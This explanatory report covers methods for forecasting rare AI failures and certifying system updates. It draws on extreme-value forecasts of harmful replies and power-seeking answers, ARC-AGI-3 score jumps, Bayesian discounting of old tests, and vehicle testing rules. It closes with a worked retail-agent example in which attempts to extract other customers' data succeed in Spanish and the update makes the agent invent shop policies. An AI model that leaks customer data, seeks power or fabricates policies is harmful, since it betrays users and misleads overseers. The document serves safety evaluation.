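Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has a p of 10⁻⁴ and one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent by the same factor, here 6/4 = 1.5. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would therefore have an exponent of −2.67, or a p of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have an exponent of −1.78, or a p of about 1.7%. A developer who had collected one reply to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost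 certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This takes less computation than sampling many replies but is only a proxy for useful help. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000.

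The extreme-value forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a single forecast can be badly wrong. Larger samples helped. With 900 queries, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

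The team also forecast the chance that the model would give at least one harmful reply when answering up to 500,000 queries once each. With samples of 1,000, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it would be to choose a misaligned answer, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

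The method depends on later queries coming from the same distribution as the sample, and it can fail even when they do. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that produces a harmful reply half the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and the forecast might then be the 1.7% from the earlier example. But 100,000 queries would include about ten of them, so at least one harmful reply would be almost certain.

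A sample taken before the release cannot include an unusual kind of query that attackers discover only afterwards. Jones and colleagues did not study how queries change after release, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries and that users may find new uses for a model. Recent conversations, like those OpenAI replays in deployment simulation, would be a more realistic sample, but they too predate the new model.

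### From 0.5% to 63% in six months

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games, shows how quickly scores can rise from a level that seemed to show no ability. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, but the best AI model when the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The other three models in its table scored between 0.10% and 0.40%.

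In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the scaffold it uses to compare models from different developers. Nobody could have extrapolated this from the March scores, which contain no usable trend. Even if the best March score had doubled every month, it would have reached only 32% by September.

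The scoring explains part of the jump. For each completed level, the score is roughly

(human actions / model's actions)²

and the foundation stops a model once it has used about five times as many actions as a typical person. A model that would need six times as many therefore scores 0. One that needs five times as many scores 4%, and one that needs 1.26 times as many scores 63%. A steady gain in efficiency would look like no progress at all, followed by a leap.

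The foundation's paper on the previous benchmark in the series, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), advised against reading much into scores below 5%. The best model in its table scored 3.0%, and ten months later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on the same benchmark. An evaluator who knew this had good reason not to treat the 0.50% score as evidence of a lasting inability.

A more direct warning came in March, when researchers hired by the foundation built scaffolds around a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one, although in another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation leaves such results off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's general intelligence, not the skill of the person who wrote the scaffold. Someone assessing a dangerous capability should include scaffolded results, since an attacker can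 write a scaffold too.

The scores don't show how much of the later rise came from better reasoning and how much from practice on similar games. The foundation suspects that developers' models had been trained on a lot of material resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used those benchmarks' colour numbering even though the prompt didn't include it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but can't rule it out.

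### Which breaks give a warning

A forecast can fail because of a saturated measure, a new training method, a new architecture or new tools. These causes differ in who can notice them before the new model is tested.

Anyone with the old results can see whether a measure is saturated, meaning that all models score near 0% or near 100%. A saturated measure cannot distinguish between the models, and a curve through their scores means little. The evaluator can add easier or harder questions, or give credit for completing part of a task. Measuring the probability of a behaviour, as Jones and colleagues do, also reveals differences between models that never show the behaviour in a small test.

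A new training method is harder for outsiders to notice. From 2019 to 2024, developers made language models much larger, but they still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before they answer, did far better. The foundation reports that even recent base models, without that reasoning, do poorly on the benchmark. A curve fitted to base models would have predicted the scores of later base models but underestimated the reasoning models that companies went on to sell.

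The developer at least knows that it has changed its method, and can try the new one on small models first. Ruan and colleagues showed that this can work for a simple technique. They used models no larger than Llama-2-7B to predict how much stronger models would gain from writing out their reasoning on mathematics problems. But they already knew the technique, and a method that does nothing for small models may still help large ones. An outside evaluator should ask what has changed in training since the models used for the forecast were built, and whether any small model has been trained with the new process.

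For a new architecture, the developer can train small versions and fit a new curve that predicts loss from computation. It can also compare the actual loss with the forecast throughout the main training run, which may reveal a large error weeks before the model is finished. The finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggests that the relationship between loss and capability may still hold for the new architecture if the training data stay the same. If the data change too, the developer needs to check that relationship again.

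New tools don't change the training loss, so developers can't use scaling laws to predict their effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A developer can test the tools it plans to sell, but other people will write new ones after the release. Testing the model with several good scaffolds beforehand gives some idea of how much the result depends on them.

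## Choosing the fresh tests and checking the decision after release

Once an evaluator has judged the simulations, earlier results and component assessments, the number of fresh tests still needed depends mainly on how much weight the old evidence gets. Suppose an earlier version of a system passed 10,000 tests without a failure, and the new version has passed 300. (The figures are invented.) If each old test counts as a fraction w of a new one, the evaluator has the equivalent of 300 + 10,000w clean tests. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about

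3/(300 + 10,000w)

| Weight of an old test | Upper bound after 300 fresh tests | Clean fresh tests needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.13% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.23% | 2,000 |
| 0 | 1% | 3,000 |

The new version would meet the 0.1% limit before anyone had tested it if the earlier evidence counted fully, but it would need ten times as many tests as it has had if that evidence didn't count at all.

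### Why the new tests can't settle the weight

Statisticians discount old data in this way with a power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^10,000 chance of passing all the old tests. The power prior raises this probability to the power w, which gives (1 − p)^(10,000w), the chance of passing 10,000w tests. An evaluator with several old data sets can give each its own weight, as *From priors to performance* (2026) explains.

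The 300 clean tests are weak evidence that the two versions agree, so they are a poor basis for deciding how much weight to give the old results. If the new version failed once in 500 tests, almost seven times the old version's upper bound, it would still have a 55% chance of passing all 300. An evaluator can treat the weight as unknown and estimate it with a variant called the normalized power prior. If the evaluator starts by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average weight is 0.5, and the 300 clean tests raise it only to about 0.53.

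More data don't fully solve the problem. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves for a common family of statistical models that, as the data grow, the estimated weight shrinks to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't approach one even if they agree completely. In an example from *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022), the two data sets gave estimates of 16% and 17% for the increase in a risk, a difference well within the margin of error. The average weight was still only 0.58, according to a rough calculation from the published figures.

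The weight therefore has to come from what the evaluator knows about the change. *On the normalized power prior* (2020) describes the common practice of fixing the weight and reporting how the result varies between no borrowing and full borrowing. The most useful figure for a certification is the lowest weight at which the system would still pass, which is 0.27 with 300 fresh tests and a limit of 0.1%. Engineers can then debate whether the two versions are similar enough to justify that weight, preferably before they see the new results.

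### When the new version is thought to be better

Developers usually believe that an update is an improvement, and that belief can replace the weight. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much the belief can contribute to an assessment of the new system. One of their examples is a new emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. The assessor states only how sure they are that the old system's failure rate is below some limit and how sure they are that the new system is no worse. Many probability distributions fit these two beliefs, and the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, finds the one that makes the new system look worst.

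Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Both beliefs are then true with a probability of at least 89%. In the worst case, the remaining 11% belongs to a new system that fails every time, so before any tests the expected failure rate is

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 11%

Clean tests soon rule out such a bad system. The worst-case figure falls to 0.5% after ten tests and to 0.104% after 1,000. But it is 0.100% after 10,000 and can never go lower, because the assessor has given no reason to think the new system is better than the old one's limit.

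The same reasoning can be applied to the system with 10,000 old tests and 300 new ones. The old tests make the evaluator about 95% sure that the old version's failure rate is below 0.03%. Let g be the total doubt, which is 5% plus the doubt that the new version is no worse. The worst-case 95% upper bound y on the new version's failure rate then satisfies

g(1 − y)³⁰⁰ / [g(1 − y)³⁰⁰ + (1 − g)(1 − 0.0003)³⁰⁰] = 0.05

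| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Upper bound on its failure rate | Weight that gives the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.43% | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.28% | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.09% | 0.29 |

If an evaluator is 90% sure of the update, the old tests should get only 4% of their weight. To meet a limit of 0.1% with 300 tests, the evaluator would need to be about 99% sure, which few people could justify for a retrained language model.

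Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's probability distribution as the starting point for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, after 10,000 clean tests, this seemingly cautious choice gives an expected failure rate of 0.008%, but the true worst case is 0.014%. The lower figure is too optimistic because tests quickly expose a very unreliable system, but an improvement might make that system fail just rarely enough to pass.

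The lower limit on the worst-case figure disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the old system never fails. In the shutdown example, 50% confidence in this would lower the figure after 10,000 tests without a failure from 0.1% to about 0.004%. Engineers may be able to justify that confidence for a small program they have verified mathematically, but probably not for a neural network.

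Other work applies the method to related problems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that the method also covers an unchanged system that moves to a new environment. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) extends it to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

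### Where to place the fresh tests

The evaluator should first test any property that no borrowed evidence covers, such as how an agent uses a new tool. Next, the evaluator should test whatever the developer changed, such as a shuttle's braking, and any behaviour that retraining could have altered by accident.

Other tests should cover the edges of the validated range, where a small error in the transfer argument can matter most, and it is best to combine these edges. For example, a shuttle validated up to 50 km/h, with a full load and on wet roads, should make some stops with all three at once.

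The evaluator should also run more tests where the simulator's error is largest or least predictable. To estimate the average error as precisely as possible, the number of tests in each condition should be proportional to

share of use × spread of the simulator's error

where the spread is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose a company can afford 200 real stops to check the simulated stopping distance of a delivery robot:

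| Surface | Share of use | Spread of the error | Stops in proportion to use | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | 0.2 m | 160 | 84 |
| Wet | 15% | 0.8 m | 30 | 63 |
| Icy | 5% | 2.0 m | 10 | 53 |

The company then weights each surface's average error by that surface's share of use. The 200 stops give as precise an estimate as about 450 stops divided in proportion to use. The company won't know the spreads at the start, but about ten stops on each surface would give a rough idea of them. If a long stop on ice is especially dangerous, the company should run even more tests on ice than the formula gives.

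Tests placed this way are good at finding faults, but the rule of three applies only to a random sample of real use. An evaluator who needs a failure rate should therefore keep a separate random sample and leave the targeted tests out of it.

### How authorities test automated vehicles

The new UN rules for automated driving let authorities choose some of the tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs, though the company sells software for measuring test coverage and so has an interest in a strict reading. Manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they use to judge whether their tests cover the operational design domain, the conditions they designed the system for. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and road tests together provide enough coverage.

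The manufacturer proposes the measure of coverage and the target, so it could choose ones that are easy to meet. The assessor's confirmatory tests make this harder. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission proposal from April 2026 under which assessors would take scenarios partly from the claims in the safety case. They could test within the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. For example, if a manufacturer claims that a car can drive in moderate rain, an assessor might test it in light rain, in the heaviest rain allowed and in a downpour, where the car should detect that it has left its intended conditions and respond safely.

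Under an SAE proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors could also point out situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests, and they could vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges. In another SAE proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the purpose of confirmatory testing is to check the accuracy of the manufacturer's own tests. Repeating those tests can show that the reported results are accurate, but assessors need new scenarios to find out whether the manufacturer left out something important.

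Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer would repeat a test after an apparent failure. If the result was the same, the manufacturer would develop a remedy and give the assessor evidence for it. If the results differed, the manufacturer and assessor would discuss the discrepancy and agree on the next steps. A single passing repeat is weak evidence against an intermittent fault. If the fault appears in one run out of ten, the repeat has a 90% chance of passing, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault again.

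These details come from proposals for the guidance document and may still change. The UN's vehicle standards forum could adopt the document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

### Cheap tests that trigger costly ones

Language models change too often for developers to run every expensive test on every version. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) recommends testing in two tiers. He wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

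In the first tier, every general-purpose model takes a relatively cheap set of capability benchmarks and some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control, possibly with simulated users. A model moves on to more expensive tests of specific risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, only if it reaches a capability threshold, raises a red flag, or is intended for a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis. Vanschoren suggests that a group of experts from several fields should set the threshold. He also suggests revising safety benchmarks about every six months, because they go out of date as models improve.

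Vanschoren designed the tiers to help decide which models pose a systemic risk, but developers could use the same idea for updates. Suppose a company releases 50 updates a year, and five of them make a dangerous change. A full assessment takes 40 working days and a quick test takes one. If the quick test flags 90% of the dangerous updates and 10% of the others, the company will run about nine full assessments a year. This takes roughly 410 days of work, instead of 2,000 for fully assessing every update, but the quick test misses a dangerous update about once every two years.

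The company can't know the 90% figure without checking some of the updates that passed, so it should choose a few at random for a full assessment. It should also set the trigger low, since a false alarm wastes 40 days of work but a miss could do serious harm. If the quick tests don't measure a high-consequence property, the company should test that property separately every time.

### What to check after release

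Before release, the evaluator should record a forecast for each important claim, as OpenAI did with its simulations of ChatGPT. The record should specify how to measure the result and how far it may differ from the forecast. Without a recorded forecast, almost any result can seem to agree with the assessment.

Serious failures may be too rare to reveal a problem quickly, so evaluators also need measures that respond earlier. In October 2026 the European Commission submitted a paper to the UN working group on automated driving that distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. GlobalAutoRegs reports that researchers tested leading indicators on data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time, compared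 with 83% for the time left before a collision at current speeds. The data came from human drivers, so regulators still need to check whether the same measures predict crashes of automated vehicles.

The company should also monitor the assumptions behind the borrowed evidence. A filter tested in English may need a new assessment once more customers write in another language, even if nobody has reported a failure. The same is true if conversations become longer, a supplier changes a component or the system gets a new tool. For each assumption, the company should decide in advance what change will trigger a new assessment, whom to inform and whether the system will stay in service in the meantime.

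A source of evidence may also turn out to be wrong, for instance because a grader missed failures or a supplier mislabelled its test data. The evaluator then sets that source's weight to zero and recalculates the result. This is quick only if the company has kept a list of the claims that depend on each source. If the corrected result no longer supports the approval, the company shouldn't wait for a formal deadline, such as the six months that the EU's Code allows for replacing a reference model.

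### A complete decision for a customer-service agent

An online retailer wants to replace the language model in its customer-service agent with an updated version. The agent answers questions and pays refunds, and the update would also let it cancel orders. The retailer is reusing a supplier's filter against attempts to obtain other customers' data, and has tested the agent with simulated customers. About 30% of its customers write in Spanish and the rest in English. The retailer's own risk committee makes the decision. (The retailer and all its figures are invented.)

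The committee sets the limits, the weight of the old evidence and the fresh tests before anyone sees new results:

| Claim | Borrowed evidence | Weakest assumption | Fresh test required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 leads to an unauthorised refund | 10,000 audited conversations with the old model, none with such a refund | The new model follows the refund rules as well as the old one | 2,000 randomly chosen recent requests, on a copy of the order system |
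| The agent resolves at least 65% of requests | 1,800 simulated conversations, 80% successful | Simulated customers behave like real ones | 200 tasks, each with a person and a simulated customer |
| The agent invents shop policies in fewer than 2% of replies | The old model's audit, which found this in 0.5% of replies | The update did not affect honesty | 500 questions to both models, then 2,000 replies checked by staff if the new model does worse by at least 1 point |
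| Fewer than 5% of attempts to obtain another customer's data succeed | The supplier's tests, in which the filter blocked 99% of attempts in English | Spanish attempts are as easy to detect | 300 attempts in each language on the complete agent |
| Fewer than 1% of cancellations are wrong | None | None, because there is nothing to transfer | 300 cancellation requests, including ambiguous ones |

For refunds, the committee gives the old conversations a weight of 0.1, so they count as 1,000 tests and the retailer needs 2,000 more. The new model passes all 2,000, which puts the upper bound at 0.1%. The conservative Bayesian calculation gives a similar worst-case bound, 0.09%, if the committee is 90% sure that the new model is no worse than the old one.

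The agent resolves 74% of the 200 tasks with people. It resolves 82% of the same tasks with simulated customers, compared with 80% of the other 1,800, so the tasks were probably slightly easier than usual. With a coefficient of 0.5 fixed beforehand, the corrected estimate is

0.74 − 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.80) = 73%

and the lower 95% limit is about 68%. The claim holds, although the simulation alone would have been too optimistic.

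On the questions about shop policies, the new model gives nine wrong answers where the old one was right, and corrects three of the old one's mistakes. The net increase is six wrong answers out of 500, or 1.2 points, so staff have to check 2,000 replies. They find 20 invented policies, a rate of 1% with an upper bound of about 1.5%. The update has made the agent less honest, but the agent is still within the limit.

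Three of the 300 attempts in English to obtain another customer's data succeed. The upper bound on the success rate is 2.6%, at least for the kinds of attack the testers thought of. In Spanish, 39 of 300 succeed, or 13%, so the claim fails. The supplier's 99% figure was probably correct, but it covered only English.

The retailer first wanted to promise fewer than one wrong cancellation in 1,000, which would have taken 3,000 tests without borrowed evidence. It decided instead to delay every cancellation by a day so that customers can undo mistakes. Because a mistake then does less harm, the committee accepts a limit of 1%, and the agent passes the 300 tests this requires.

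The committee approves the agent for conversations in English. Staff will answer customers who write in Spanish until the filter passes the same test in that language. The approval applies to one version of the model, the filter and the agent's instructions, and the supplier has agreed to announce changes to the filter in advance.

The committee records a forecast that 1% of replies will contain an invented policy. Staff will check 2,000 random replies each week, so they should find about 20. The committee has to choose how many will reopen the assessment:

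| Number that reopens the assessment | Chance of a false alarm in a year if the rate stays at 1% | Chance of an alarm within a week if it rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 68% | 96% |
| 35 | about 8% | 81% |

It chooses 35. If the rate rises to the claim's limit of 2%, staff will have a 96% chance of noticing within two weeks. The committee will also reopen the assessment if the agent resolves fewer than 65% of requests in a month or starts receiving Spanish messages by mistake.

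Two months later, the retailer discovers that its audit of the old model missed refunds paid as store credit. The 10,000 conversations no longer count, and the upper bound on unauthorised refunds rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. The claims about data theft and cancellations are unaffected because they are based on tests of the new agent. The committee requires staff to approve every refund until the agent passes another 1,000 tests.
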